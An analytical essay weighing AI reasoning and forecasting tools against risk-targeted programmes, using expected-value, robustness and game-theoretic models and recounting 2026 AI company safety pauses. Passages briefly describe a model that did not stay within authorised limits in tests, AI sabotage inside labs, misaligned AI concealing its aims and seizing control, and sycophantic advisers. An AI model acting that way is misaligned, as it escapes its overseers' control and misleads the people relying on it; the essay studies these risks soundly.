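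Douglas and Forethought both stress that people can build tools without anyone's permission. That is an advantage over a treaty, which is useless until governments sign it, but it only makes it easier to get the tools built. Douglas suspects that the best version of the idea might have to give people some direct influence and power, as well as aids to reasoning and coordination, though he says he is confused about how central this is.

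### Best for each risk, or best on average

Better reasoning might seem too convenient an answer to four very different dangers. Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016) explains when such convenience should worry us. In Lewis's example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too.

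Eleanor should be suspicious even if the arts and human welfare tend to go together. Lewis compares this to athletics, where people who run fast also tend to throw far, but the best runner is rarely the best thrower. One reason is that elite athletes specialize in one event, which hurts their performance in the other. Another is chance, since many people run nearly as fast as the champion and one of them will probably throw further.

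If there were 20 possible projects and their rankings against the four risks were completely unrelated, the project that was best against misalignment would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of also being best against the other three. The real rankings are probably related, which makes the coincidence more likely. Lewis says it is also less surprising when there are few options, or when a few are far better than the rest. But targeted projects are like the specialised athletes, because people design each one to do well against one risk. It would be very surprising if a forecasting system beat every targeted project against the risk that project was designed for.

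A project can still reduce total risk the most without being the best way to reduce any one risk. Suppose the four risks are equally large and each has one targeted project, which cuts that risk by 10% and does nothing about the others. Each targeted project then reduces the total by 2.5%. Reasoning tools that cost the same and cut every risk by 3% would reduce the total by 3%, so they would be the best choice overall. If they cut each risk by only 2%, any of the targeted projects would be better.

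Lewis makes the same concession. He is suspicious of the claim that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste, but much less suspicious of the weaker claim that it is clearly superior all things considered. A comment under his essay compares the argument to the Tinbergen rule in economics, which says that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has independent targets. One kind of tool probably won't be enough to bring each of the four risks below some acceptable level, but reducing the total risk as much as possible is only one target.

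So Lewis's warning refutes the claim that reasoning tools are the best response to each risk, but few people make that claim. Todd and 80,000 Hours say that the tools would help with many problems, a much weaker claim. Douglas goes further, suggesting that improving reasoning and coordination might deserve higher priority than technical alignment work, but that is a judgement about overall priorities.

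Lewis is also suspicious when people learn of an important new problem and conclude that they should carry on with what they already supported. 80,000 Hours first published an article on improving decisions in important institutions in 2017, before the current interest in generative AI. But as Lewis says, being biased doesn't make anyone wrong, and 80,000 Hours only "sometimes" recommends work on AI decision-making tools.

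He suggests that people's choice of projects is a better test than guessing at their motives. If the new problem is the main reason for the work, it should change which projects they choose. Someone who wants reasoning tools mainly because of AI risk should probably build them first for the officials and company managers who will make the most dangerous decisions. If they would rather build a general fact-checker for newspaper readers, they should explain why that does more to reduce the risk.

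### How many people should work on it

Supporters of the tools may disagree less than they seem to about how many people should build them. 80,000 Hours suggests a few hundred people. Forethought's figure is 30% of everyone working on existential risk, but that includes people building risk-targeted applications. The size of the disagreement also depends on how many people work on existential risk, since 300 people would be 30% of a field of 1,000.

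Forethought argues for moving so many people on the grounds that they could help direct a much larger amount of work by AI systems, in an area that few have explored. It also thinks many people could contribute at once, whereas in politics they may compete for influence over a few important decisions.

80,000 Hours bases its lower figure mainly on concerns that the field is immature and that some projects could do harm, not on the benefits being spread too thinly. It says that a small speed-up could be consequential. There are few concrete jobs, so many people would have to start their own projects without knowing which work will prove useful. Better forecasting systems might make AI better at planning, which could be dangerous if the AI were misaligned, and a group with much better tools than everyone else might use them to seize power. 80,000 Hours does expect some of the work to have very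 little impact, partly because companies may build the same tools. Neither organisation derives its figure from an estimate of how much risk each additional person would remove.

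## Comparing a small effect on every risk with a large effect on one

This comparison requires the probability of each catastrophe and how much a given piece of work would reduce it. Nobody has measured either for the four risks from AI, so all the numbers used here are illustrative. They can still show how large an effect the tools would need to beat targeted work, and which unknowns affect the result most.

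Call the probability of risk i rᵢ, and let eᵢ be the fraction by which the tools cut it. If misaligned AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the tools cut that risk by 1%, the chance falls to 9.9%, a saving of 0.1 percentage points. Over all the risks, the tools save

Σᵢ rᵢ eᵢ

The same money could instead pay for a programme aimed at risk j, which cuts that risk by a fraction tⱼ. The programme may also have cross-effects, good or bad, on the other risks. If cᵢ is the fraction by which it cuts each other risk i (negative when it makes that risk worse), it saves

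rⱼ tⱼ + Σᵢ rᵢ cᵢ, adding up over every risk except j

### The break-even point

Leave the cross-effects at zero for now, and divide both savings by the total risk R. The tools save more when

Σᵢ (rᵢ/R) eᵢ > (rⱼ/R) tⱼ

The left side is the average effect of the tools, with each risk weighted by its share of the total. The right side is the effect of the targeted programme multiplied by its own risk's share. If the programme cuts its risk by 5% and the four risks are equal, the tools break even when their average effect is a 1.25% cut (0.25 × 5%). If that one risk makes up 70% of the total, they break even at 3.5%. The size of the total doesn't change the break-even point, so someone who puts it at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% get the same result if they agree on the shares.

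The donor can choose which programme to fund, so the tools have to beat the best one, which need not be aimed at the largest risk. Misalignment might make up 70% of the total risk but be so hard to reduce that a programme could cut it by only 1%. That would lower the total by 0.7%, so the tools would do better if their average effect were above 0.7%. A programme that cut misuse by 20% would be harder to beat, because it would lower the total by 2% even if misuse made up only a tenth of it.

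A donor who doesn't know each risk's share of the total should use the shares she expects. Suppose she is sure that one of the four risks makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, but doesn't know which is the largest. Each then has an expected share of (70 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = 25%, so the break-even point drops from 3.5% to 1.25%. Her ignorance strengthens the case for reasoning tools only because it makes a targeted programme less valuable in expectation, since she would probably aim it at one of the smaller risks. Anything that helped her identify the largest risk would make targeted work more attractive.

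If a programme aimed at one risk also affects the others, even slightly, the break-even point can change a lot, because the other risks make up most of the total. With four equal risks, a programme that cuts only its own risk by 5% does as much as tools that cut every risk by 1.25%. If the programme also cut each of the other three by 0.5%, the tools would need to cut every risk by about 1.6% to match it. If it instead made each of the other three 1% worse, the tools would need to cut every risk by only 0.5%.

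Adding up the reductions in each risk overstates the total benefit a little, since a world that escapes one catastrophe can still suffer another. With four independent risks of 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Cutting one of the risks by 5% lowers that chance by about 0.36 points, less than the 0.5 given by addition. But cutting all four by 1.25% lowers it by almost the same amount, so the comparison holds.

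The risks may not be independent. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a future in which disinformation, cyberattacks, easier access to weapons, unemployment and other harms make one another worse until together they amount to a catastrophe. Bales considers this future plausible enough to explore, but doesn't claim that it is the most probable one.

In a crude model, the probability of catastrophe is proportional to four harms multiplied together. A 5% cut in one harm would then cut the whole risk by 5%, four times as much as when the risks were separate and equal. If reasoning tools cut all four harms by 1%, the whole risk would fall by 3.9%, also nearly four times as much. The cut the tools must make in every harm to match a 5% cut in one therefore hardly changes, rising from 1.25% to 1.27%. Targeted work would gain more if one harm drove most of the others and a programme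 could address that one.

### What a 1% effect would take

The effect of the tools on any one risk depends on four quantities. Let m be the share of the risk that comes from correctable mistakes. Let u be the tools' reach, meaning the share of the important decisions whose makers use and heed them. Let q be the share of the mistakes within reach that the tools correct. Finally, let h be the harm the tools do, as a fraction of the same risk. Then

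e = m × u × q − h

Take a risk of which 60% comes from correctable mistakes. The tools reach 20% of the decisions and correct 10% of the mistakes they reach, but they also add 0.2% to the risk, perhaps by helping an attacker to plan. Their effect is

e = 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.002 = 0.01

or 1%. That may seem disappointing for a tool that a fifth of the most important decision-makers take seriously, which would be a remarkable success for any new product. The effect is small because the formula multiplies three fractions together.

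| Term | Value in the example | Effect if the term is half as large | Effect if it is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share from correctable mistakes (m) | 0.6 | 0.4% | 1.8% (at the maximum of 1) |
| Reach (u) | 0.2 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Share of mistakes corrected (q) | 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Harm (h) | 0.002 | 1.1% | 0.8% |

Halving m, u or q more than halves the net effect, because the benefit halves while the harm stays the same. The tools would have to reach about 24% of the decisions instead of 20% to get from 1% to the 1.25% they would need against one of four equal risks. That sounds possible, but to get to 3.5%, they would have to reach about 62%.

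However, developers can't improve m. If m were only a tenth, the same tools with the same users would have a benefit and a harm of 0.2% each, which would cancel out.

The formula also assumes that people who use the tools are as likely to make dangerous mistakes as people who don't. This probably overstates the benefit, since overconfident executives may be the least likely to want a second opinion. If the users make 20% of the decisions but only 5% of the dangerous mistakes, the benefit falls from 1.2% to 0.3%, and the net effect to 0.1%. And the formula assumes that each corrected mistake lowers the risk on its own, which isn't true in Yudkowsky's scenario, where correcting most of the developers isn't enough to prevent the catastrophe.

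Whether harm grows with reach depends on who does it. A few plotters could do most of the harm with a tool that hardly anyone else had adopted, and wider use by everyone else would then leave h about where it was. But ordinary users who trust bad forecasts will do more harm as their numbers grow. If harm is proportional to reach, so that h = k × u, the formula becomes

e = u × (m × q − k)

Wider use multiplies whatever effect the tools already have, whether good or bad, so a developer can't make a harmful tool beneficial by getting more people to use it.

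All four terms can differ from one risk to another, which matters most if the tools are weakest against the largest risk. Suppose they cut three of the risks by 1% and the fourth by 0.2%. If the risks are equal, the average effect is 0.8%. If the fourth makes up 70% of the total, the average falls to 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.2% = 0.44%, and the break-even point against a programme aimed at that risk rises to 3.5%, eight times what the tools achieve. If the fourth makes up only 10%, the average is 0.92%. Two people who agree on how much the tools reduce each risk could therefore still disagree by a factor of two about the tools' total value, because they disagree about which risk is largest.

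### A budget split four ways

When the four risks are equal, tools with a 1% effect fall short of the 1.25% they need to match a targeted programme. But the tools help whichever risk turns out to be real, while a targeted programme may be useless because its one risk may not be. That reliability might have value in itself, which is worth testing.

Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. In each, one of the four risks has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other three are harmless. A targeted programme cuts its own risk by 5%, so it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points in one world and by nothing in the others. The tools lower it by 0.1 points in every world. The donor could instead split the same budget equally between four targeted programmes, one for each risk. If a quarter of the money achieves a quarter of the reduction, the split lowers the chance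 of catastrophe by 0.125 points in every world.

| Option | Points saved in the four worlds | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One targeted programme | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning tools | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Split budget | 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

An option's regret in a given world is how much less it saves there than the best available option would. The best option in each world is the programme aimed at that world's risk, which saves 0.5. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest.

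The split budget does better than the tools in every world and by all three measures, and it is just as robust. A donor who wants something that works in every world can fund all four programmes, so the tools should be judged by whether they do more good than that mixture. Their supporters often compare them instead with a single targeted programme, which might address the wrong risk.

Someone who believes the four worlds are equally likely, and who only wants the lowest chance of catastrophe, has no reason to care about robustness. She can average the chance of catastrophe across the four worlds. With one targeted programme, the average is (9.5 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = 9.875%. Splitting the budget gives the same figure, and the tools give 9.9%.

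Robustness becomes valuable when she doesn't trust her probabilities. If there is really only a 10% chance that misalignment is dangerous, a programme aimed at misalignment saves 0.05 points on average, while the split still saves 0.125.

### Choosing without probabilities

Operations researchers call a situation deeply uncertain when people can list the possibilities but can't rank them by likelihood, or when they know only that they don't know. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine robust satisficing, a rule that many of these researchers recommend for such cases. As *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) explains it, the decision-maker asks what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances.

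In the four worlds, the answer depends on what counts as good enough. If the standard is to save at least 0.1 points, the tools and the split budget both meet it in every world. If it is 0.12, the tools fail in every world. If it is 0.3, only a single targeted programme succeeds, and only in one of the four worlds. A supporter of the tools who appeals to robustness under this rule has to say how large a reduction in risk is good enough, and defend that figure.

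Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that robust satisficing may have some of the virtues of approval voting, in which voters can support every candidate they find acceptable. Each possible world would be like a voter who approves every option that does well enough there. They also raise the worry that counting worlds this way amounts to giving each one a probability, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out, though they think there may be an answer. The count is also easy to manipulate. If a donor listed ten varieties of misalignment but only one variety of each other risk, a misalignment programme could succeed in ten worlds out of thirteen.

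Minimax regret has a different problem, which is that adding options the donor doesn't choose can change which of two others ranks higher. Suppose the only options are the misalignment programme and the tools. In the misalignment world, the tools save 0.4 points less than the programme. In each of the other worlds, the programme saves 0.1 points less than the tools. The programme has the smaller maximum regret, so by this rule the donor should choose it. But when all four programmes were available, the tools had a smaller maximum regret than any single programme.

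In practice, analysts also use simulations to compare strategies. Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research institute RAND, tests strategies in a very large number of simulated futures. One early study by Robalino and Lempert, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe, compared a carbon tax, subsidies for efficient technology, and a combination of the two. The researchers modeled how people choose their energy, ran the model with 1,611 combinations of plausible values for its unknowns, and looked for the policy with low regret across them. A mixture wasn't automatically the best option, since the combination did better than the tax alone under certain conditions, such as when people had varied preferences and could learn about new technologies by adopting them.

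Analysts using the method then look for futures in which their favourite strategy fails, so that they can design a better one. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of planners who use a first round of results to think of new arrangements of flood walls. The split budget is a similar improvement. Once a donor sees that each targeted programme fails in three worlds out of four, the obvious remedy is to combine them.

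### A world nobody foresaw

The case for the tools improves if we add a fifth world, as likely as each of the others, where the danger is something nobody has thought of. No targeted programme reduces that danger, but we assume the tools still save 0.1 points.

The expected values are now equal. A single programme saves 0.5/5 = 0.1, the split budget saves 0.125 × 4/5 = 0.1, and the tools save 0.1. Someone who looks only at the worst case would choose the tools, because only they save anything in the fifth world. Someone who follows minimax regret would still split the budget. The split budget's regret in the fifth world is 0.1, so its largest regret remains 0.375, compared with 0.4 for the tools.

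The tie depends on giving the unforeseen danger a probability of 20%. The split has the higher expected value if the danger is less likely, and the tools do if it is more likely. The tie also depends on the tools working as well in the fifth world as in the others, which seems optimistic. Nobody can ask a forecasting system about a danger they haven't imagined, and even if the system produced a forecast about it unprompted, it would have few precedents to draw on. If the tools saved only 0.05 points there, their expected value would fall to 0.09 and the split would be ahead again.

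Mogensen and Thorstad raise the possibility that options that do well enough in every foreseen scenario are also more likely to avoid catastrophe in unforeseen ones, though they aren't sure whether to endorse it. The five worlds show why relying on this is risky. The split budget does better than the tools in every foreseen world but achieves nothing in the unforeseen one. The tools can help in that fifth world only if they have some way of working on a danger they weren't designed for, and success against familiar dangers is weak evidence that they do.

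### Diminishing returns

The assumption of constant returns is probably wrong, because the first researchers on a neglected problem usually find the easiest improvements. If a programme's effect grows with the square root of its budget, a quarter of the budget produces half the effect. Splitting the budget then saves 0.25 points in each of the original four worlds, two and a half times as much as the tools save.

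But the tools have diminishing returns too, so the first money spent on them does the most good. If the same square-root rule applies to them and the effects add up, the donor's best plan is to put about 14% of the budget into the tools and divide the rest equally between the four targeted programmes. That saves about 0.27 points in every world, compared with 0.25 without the tools. So the tools can deserve a share of the money even if spending the whole budget on them would save far less than splitting it between the four programmes. That claim is much easier to defend than the claim that the tools should get all the money.

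How large a share depends on what other people are already funding. If others have spent heavily on alignment research and hardly anything on reasoning tools, the easy improvements in alignment may already have been made, while those in the tools remain. Few projects are building reasoning tools, which is a reason to favour these tools, though a weaker one if companies are about to build the same things.

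Some work, by contrast, achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. A company that secures three of its four data centres may have protected very little if thieves can copy the model from the fourth. If targeted programmes are like this, splitting the budget could waste all of it, so the donor would have to choose one or two risks and leave the rest. The tools would then look better by comparison, unless they also need to reach a certain size before they help, as Douglas suspects.

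### Waiting to find out

The comparison so far assumes that the donor must spend her money before learning anything about which world she is in. If she could wait until she knew, she would put the whole budget into the right programme and save 0.5 points whichever of the four worlds she was in. With constant returns, that is four times what the split budget saves and five times what the tools save.

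Waiting has a price, since work that starts late achieves less, and she may still get the answer wrong. Let p be the chance that she identifies the right risk, and d the fraction of the programme's effect that she loses through the delay. Waiting then saves

0.5 × p × (1 − d)

which is better than splitting the budget now whenever p × (1 − d) is more than a quarter. If she has a 50% chance of being right and loses 40% of the effect, she saves 0.15 points and the wait was worthwhile. If she loses 60%, she saves only 0.1 and it wasn't.

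For some of these risks, the evidence may arrive too late. A misaligned system that concealed its aims might give no clear sign of them until it acted, and gradual disempowerment may become obvious only once it is irreversible. A donor can hedge by spending half of her money now and keeping the rest. If she later learns for certain which programme is right, and loses nothing by waiting, splitting the first half four ways and giving the second half to that programme would yield 0.0625 + 0.25, or about 0.31 points.

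Funders sometimes give less than they could. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, once said it was recommending much less giving than it wanted to. It could have given more by lowering its standards or asking others to make grants on its behalf, but it thought building its own capacity was more pressing.

Reasoning tools may be easier to redirect to another risk than a targeted programme. A team could move a forecasting system from questions about pathogens to questions about coups with fairly little extra work, whereas a laboratory that studies pathogens would be no use against a coup. The table of four worlds leaves out this advantage because nobody in it can change course. But cash is more flexible still, so a donor who mainly wants flexibility might do better to keep her money.

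Reasoning tools might also help other people find out which risk is largest. If ten more donors, each with the same budget, chose one of the four programmes at random, each would have a 25% chance of choosing the right one. If the tools raised that chance to 27.5% and returns stayed constant, the extra saving would be 10 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.125 points, as much as the first donor could expect from a targeted programme of her own.

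I think a donor who added this to a complete estimate of e would count it twice, because choosing what to fund is one of the decisions that matter.

Still, an estimate of reach that covered only ministers and company heads would miss it. The benefit also requires evidence that distinguishes the worlds. If today's facts would look the same in all four, even a perfect forecaster could do no better than 25%.

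### Cluelessness

All these comparisons assume that the donor can roughly estimate what each option would do, which some philosophers doubt. The best-known statement of the problem is Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. A commenter in the discussion thread for *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an EA Forum event in August 2026, gives the example of a donation that helps people in poor countries. It might slightly increase the world's population, which might slightly speed up progress and so raise the risk from AI. The added risk would be tiny, but the long-term future is so large that it might outweigh the immediate good. There are reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them.

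Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* applies the maximality rule to this problem. Under that rule, an option is acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every assignment of probabilities that the evidence allows. In the four worlds, the rule excludes the tools because the split budget has a higher expected value whatever the probabilities are. The rule is less helpful when a fifth world is added for the unforeseen danger. If the evidence allows that danger any probability between 10% and 40%, the split saves from 0.1125 points at 10% down to 0.075 at 40%, while the tools save 0.1 throughout. Neither option is better at every probability, so both are acceptable.

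DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, draws the much more radical conclusion that impartial altruism gives nobody a justification for preferring any action to any other. He argues that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences everywhere, would rank it higher. In his view, our understanding of the consequences is too coarse to give us such a reason, partly because there are important possibilities we have never thought of.

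A natural response is to build general capacity, for example with reasoning tools, so that wiser people can deal with the problem later. DiGiovanni rejects this response in a comment on Vinding (2026), *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. He says that building capacity also has a wide range of consequences, which very plausibly include large side effects on events that could fix the course of the future. If he is right, nobody would know whether h in the formula was larger or smaller than m × u × q, so the tools could not be called a safe choice. But nobody would know the sign of the cross-effects of targeted work either, so targeted programmes would gain no advantage over the tools.

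Vinding replies that uncertain side effects weaken the case for an action but don't destroy it. He adds that much of the value of capacity is the ability to act on considerations nobody has thought of yet, so being unaware of them is a reason to build capacity. DiGiovanni answers that the strength of the case is itself too vague to compare. I find Vinding's second point more relevant to reasoning tools, but like the fifth world, it needs some account of how the tools would help with a danger nobody has named.

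Elliott Thornley's entry for EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) takes a different approach. If an option isn't the best on any allowed assignment of probabilities, then under standard assumptions some lottery over the other options has a higher expected value on every allowed assignment. The tools are such an option when there are only four worlds. Drawing one of the four targeted programmes at random has an expected saving of 0.125 points in every world, which is more than the tools save, so a donor could reject the tools without assigning any probabilities. With a fifth world she couldn't, because the tools would be best if that world were likely enough. One of the competition's judges objected that an option can be the best on one allowed assignment and still look terrible on others.

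Aldred (2026) reports in *Results* that the event drew 76 essays, none of which significantly changed the judges' minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this wasn't an independent test of his argument.

His conclusion applies only to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values. He accepts that compassion, or a rule against dishonesty, can still guide what people do. A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe in the next twenty years also has a narrower question than one who wants to improve the whole future of the universe. She needs to know how much of each risk comes from correctable mistakes, who would use the tools, how often they would change their minds, and what harm the tools might do.

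## Misalignment and gradual disempowerment: outcomes that almost nobody wants

Hardly anyone wants AI systems to seize control, and few people would choose a future in which they no longer influenced their government, employer or culture. If either happens, it will probably be against the wishes of most of the people whose decisions led to it. These two risks are therefore the most promising cases for AI reasoning tools, since those people may have misjudged the consequences of their decisions.

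People may also understand that their choices add up to an outcome almost nobody wants, and still make them. A driver stuck in traffic knows that the road would be clear if half the cars had stayed at home, but she will drive to work again tomorrow. A better traffic forecast wouldn't help her, because she already expects the jam. Similarly, AI tools that only improve forecasts wouldn't help people who already see the outcome coming.

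### Underestimating a danger that proves real

Finnveden thinks most of the risk from misaligned AI comes from people underestimating it. His reason, given in his essay for Forethought, is that very few people want misaligned AI to take power by force. If it does, the people who let it happen will mostly have made a mistake. Excellent analysis of how likely an AI system is to be misaligned would therefore remove a significant part of the risk, provided that the right people trusted it.

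Fairly few decisions would have to change, such as how long to test a system or whether to let it help train its successor. Perhaps a few hundred people in companies and governments make most of them. Forethought distinguishes improving everyone's reasoning from improving the clearest thinking, and would like to see more work on which outcomes depend on each. Misalignment looks like a case where helping a small number of people might be enough.

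The weak point in Finnveden's argument is the step from "nobody wants this" to "it would be a mistake". Like the company heads in the earlier example, people may estimate the danger correctly and still go ahead. Suppose half of the risk comes from people who underestimate the danger, 30% from people who see it but fear their rivals, and 20% from people who would gamble anyway. Better estimates alone could then remove at most half of the risk. Finnveden thinks mistakes account for most of the risk, but he offers this as a judgement and doesn't derive it from data.

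Finnveden argues that advice from AI could be useful even while a lot of misalignment risk remains, in reply to the objection that nobody should trust advice from AI if it may be misaligned. Developers might have aligned their current systems and worry only about more capable ones. Or they might trust a system on questions where people can check some of its answers, while still fearing that it would suddenly turn on them later.

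Finnveden is more worried about timing. AI systems improve fastest where they get plenty of feedback. Code can be tested right away, but it may take years to learn whether policy advice was any good. Finnveden finds it plausible that AI will become good at creating dangerous technologies before it becomes good at telling people how to handle them, so he wants to speed up progress on AI advice.

Work on the tools could also make AI more dangerous. Finnveden prefers work that better draws out a model's existing abilities to work that gives it new ones, because a misaligned model could probably use its hidden abilities in a takeover whether or not anyone had discovered them. He admits that this work would also speed up AI research, but he accepts that because he thinks developers can quite likely build dangerous models by scaling up and tinkering with what they have, so better reasoning won't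 make a huge difference to how soon those models arrive. To limit the harm, he would focus on neglected abilities such as forecasting and avoid coding.

### Advice to stop

Some supporters have since extended the argument to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors, so that each generation arrives faster than the last. If AI advisers had sound judgement, they would recognise that an uncontrolled explosion is dangerous and warn the boards, ministers and investors who relied on them. People could then agree to stop short of it. This plan is attractive because developers would only have to align advisers of roughly human ability, and could use the extra time to work out how to align anything stronger.

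However, the models giving this advice would be made by the companies it was meant to restrain. A developer could train its models to stop raising such concerns, perhaps only because customers found the warnings tiresome. A sycophantic model might encourage users to do what they were already inclined to do, whether that was to be cautious or to press on. Even honest models might disagree, and a company could follow whichever one gave the advice it preferred.

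People would also have to agree on when an explosion was beginning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for this. In February, Anthropic set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The July version narrows the definition so that Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic adds that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

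Reasoning tools could help here, since the forecasting system in Forethought's design sketches starts by turning a vague question into a precise one. But the company with the most to lose from a strict definition would still choose the definition.

### Going on because rivals will

If rivals will build a dangerous system anyway, a developer who stops loses the profits and her influence over how it turns out, and hardly makes anyone safer.

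Suppose two developers can each wait for better safety methods or go on now. The technology is worth 100. They split this equally if they both wait or both go on, but a developer who goes on alone takes all of it. If either or both go on, there is a chance of a catastrophe, which wipes out the profits and costs each developer 400. These are the expected payoffs if the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 20%:

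| What they do | Payoff at 2% | Payoff at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 each | 50 each |
| Both go on | 41 each | −40 each |
| One goes on alone | 90 for her, −8 for the other | 0 for her, −80 for the other |

At 2%, each developer does better by going on, whatever the other does. She gets 90 instead of 50 if her rival waits, and 41 instead of −8 if her rival goes on. Both therefore go on and get 41, although each would have got 50 if both had waited.

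At 20%, going on alone is worth nothing, so a developer who expects her rival to wait will wait too. But if she expects her rival to go on, she will also go on, because −40 is better than −80. Two developers who both know the true danger could therefore both wait or both go on. With these payoffs, a developer should wait only if she thinks there is at least a 44% chance that her rival will. With five rivals instead of one, if any of them could undo the benefit of waiting by going on and the payoffs were otherwise the same, she would have to be about 85% sure that each would wait.

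If both developers believe the danger is 2% when it is really 20%, a tool that corrects their estimates removes the temptation to break an agreement to wait, but they still have to reach that agreement. If only one of them trusts the tool, she has even less reason to expect her rival to wait. The tool would be most useful if both trusted it and each knew that the other did.

The example assumes that a second developer adds nothing to the danger. If two racing developers cut more corners than one, a developer might do better to wait even if her rival doesn't. In the 20% case, waiting is better once her joining the race would raise the chance of catastrophe above about 29%. How much one more competitor adds to the danger is a factual question, so a developer who races because "they'll build it anyway" may be making a factual mistake that can be corrected.

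### What AI companies did in 2026

In August 2026, after a security incident involving its own AI agents, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused more training in September after further incidents. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. On 30 November, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic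 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

The companies changed their plans after learning something specific about their own systems, even though they were still competing with each other. That gives Finnveden's argument some support, but a public incident also changes a company's incentives, since it may bring lawsuits, regulators and worried customers. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is better evidence because the bad news came from OpenAI's own tests.

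But nobody has shown that AI advice or a forecast prompted any of these decisions. The information came from incidents and from safety tests, which are a product of targeted work. Finnveden's argument depends on people responding to a warning before anything has gone wrong, which is harder. A reasoning tool might have helped managers interpret the results or expect them sooner, but the 2026 pauses are mainly evidence for the value of testing.

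The pauses were also limited. A company can stop for two weeks without falling far behind its rivals. OpenAI reportedly launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after news that it had shelved the previous version, according to a headline listed beside Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary. A company that pauses releases can also keep training models and using them internally. Anthropic wrote in its February policy that the near-term danger of sabotage by AI systems was greatest inside the major AI companies, where those systems might influence the training of their successors and the evidence people use to judge them.

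Anthropic's policy shows that competition can lead even a company that understands the danger to drop a safety promise. Under the original version, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026, citing "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI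 development*.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The developer in the 20% example would wait under similar conditions.

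A supporter of reasoning tools could make two points in reply. First, Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so the new policy shows the incentives the company expected to face, not that they had already forced it to do something dangerous. Second, Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other cases too, and by July it had written that it "would strongly consider" doing so. The November pause shows that a company can hold back without having committed to it in advance.

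The loss of the promise still matters, because a rival deciding whether to wait needs to predict what Anthropic will do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi agrees with another commentator that Anthropic has stopped pretending to have red lines at which it would pause on its own, and he credits the company for its honesty. If he is right, the original promise was never as strong as it looked, and rivals would have been unwise to rely on it.

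These decisions suggest that information can persuade a developer to accept a short delay or postpone a release, but fear of rivals limits how much more it will promise. Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the whole industry would probably work best if third parties oversaw every leading developer. Governments or some other outside body would have to act for that to happen, and they too could be making correctable mistakes, since many legislators know far less about the danger than Anthropic does.

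One option that would suit them is the non-partisan government agency Finnveden proposes, which would use the best available AI to advise on policy. His model is the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States set up in the 1970s partly so that Congress would depend less on figures from the executive branch. Such an agency could make a government less dependent on advice from the AI companies. He also suggests having people agree on which AI methods to trust before anyone knows what conclusions those methods will produce. Two rival companies might accept the same forecasting system today, but either could reject it once its forecasts implied that they should stop.

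### Losing influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment involves far more people and no single decision to stop. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by asking why governments and markets serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that governments and markets cannot work without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

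In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output. Companies grow and sell coffee for ordinary people because ordinary people have wages to spend. If AI systems did most of the work, a much smaller share of output would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Companies would also have less reason to train people for jobs that AI might soon do, which would make human workers even less competitive.

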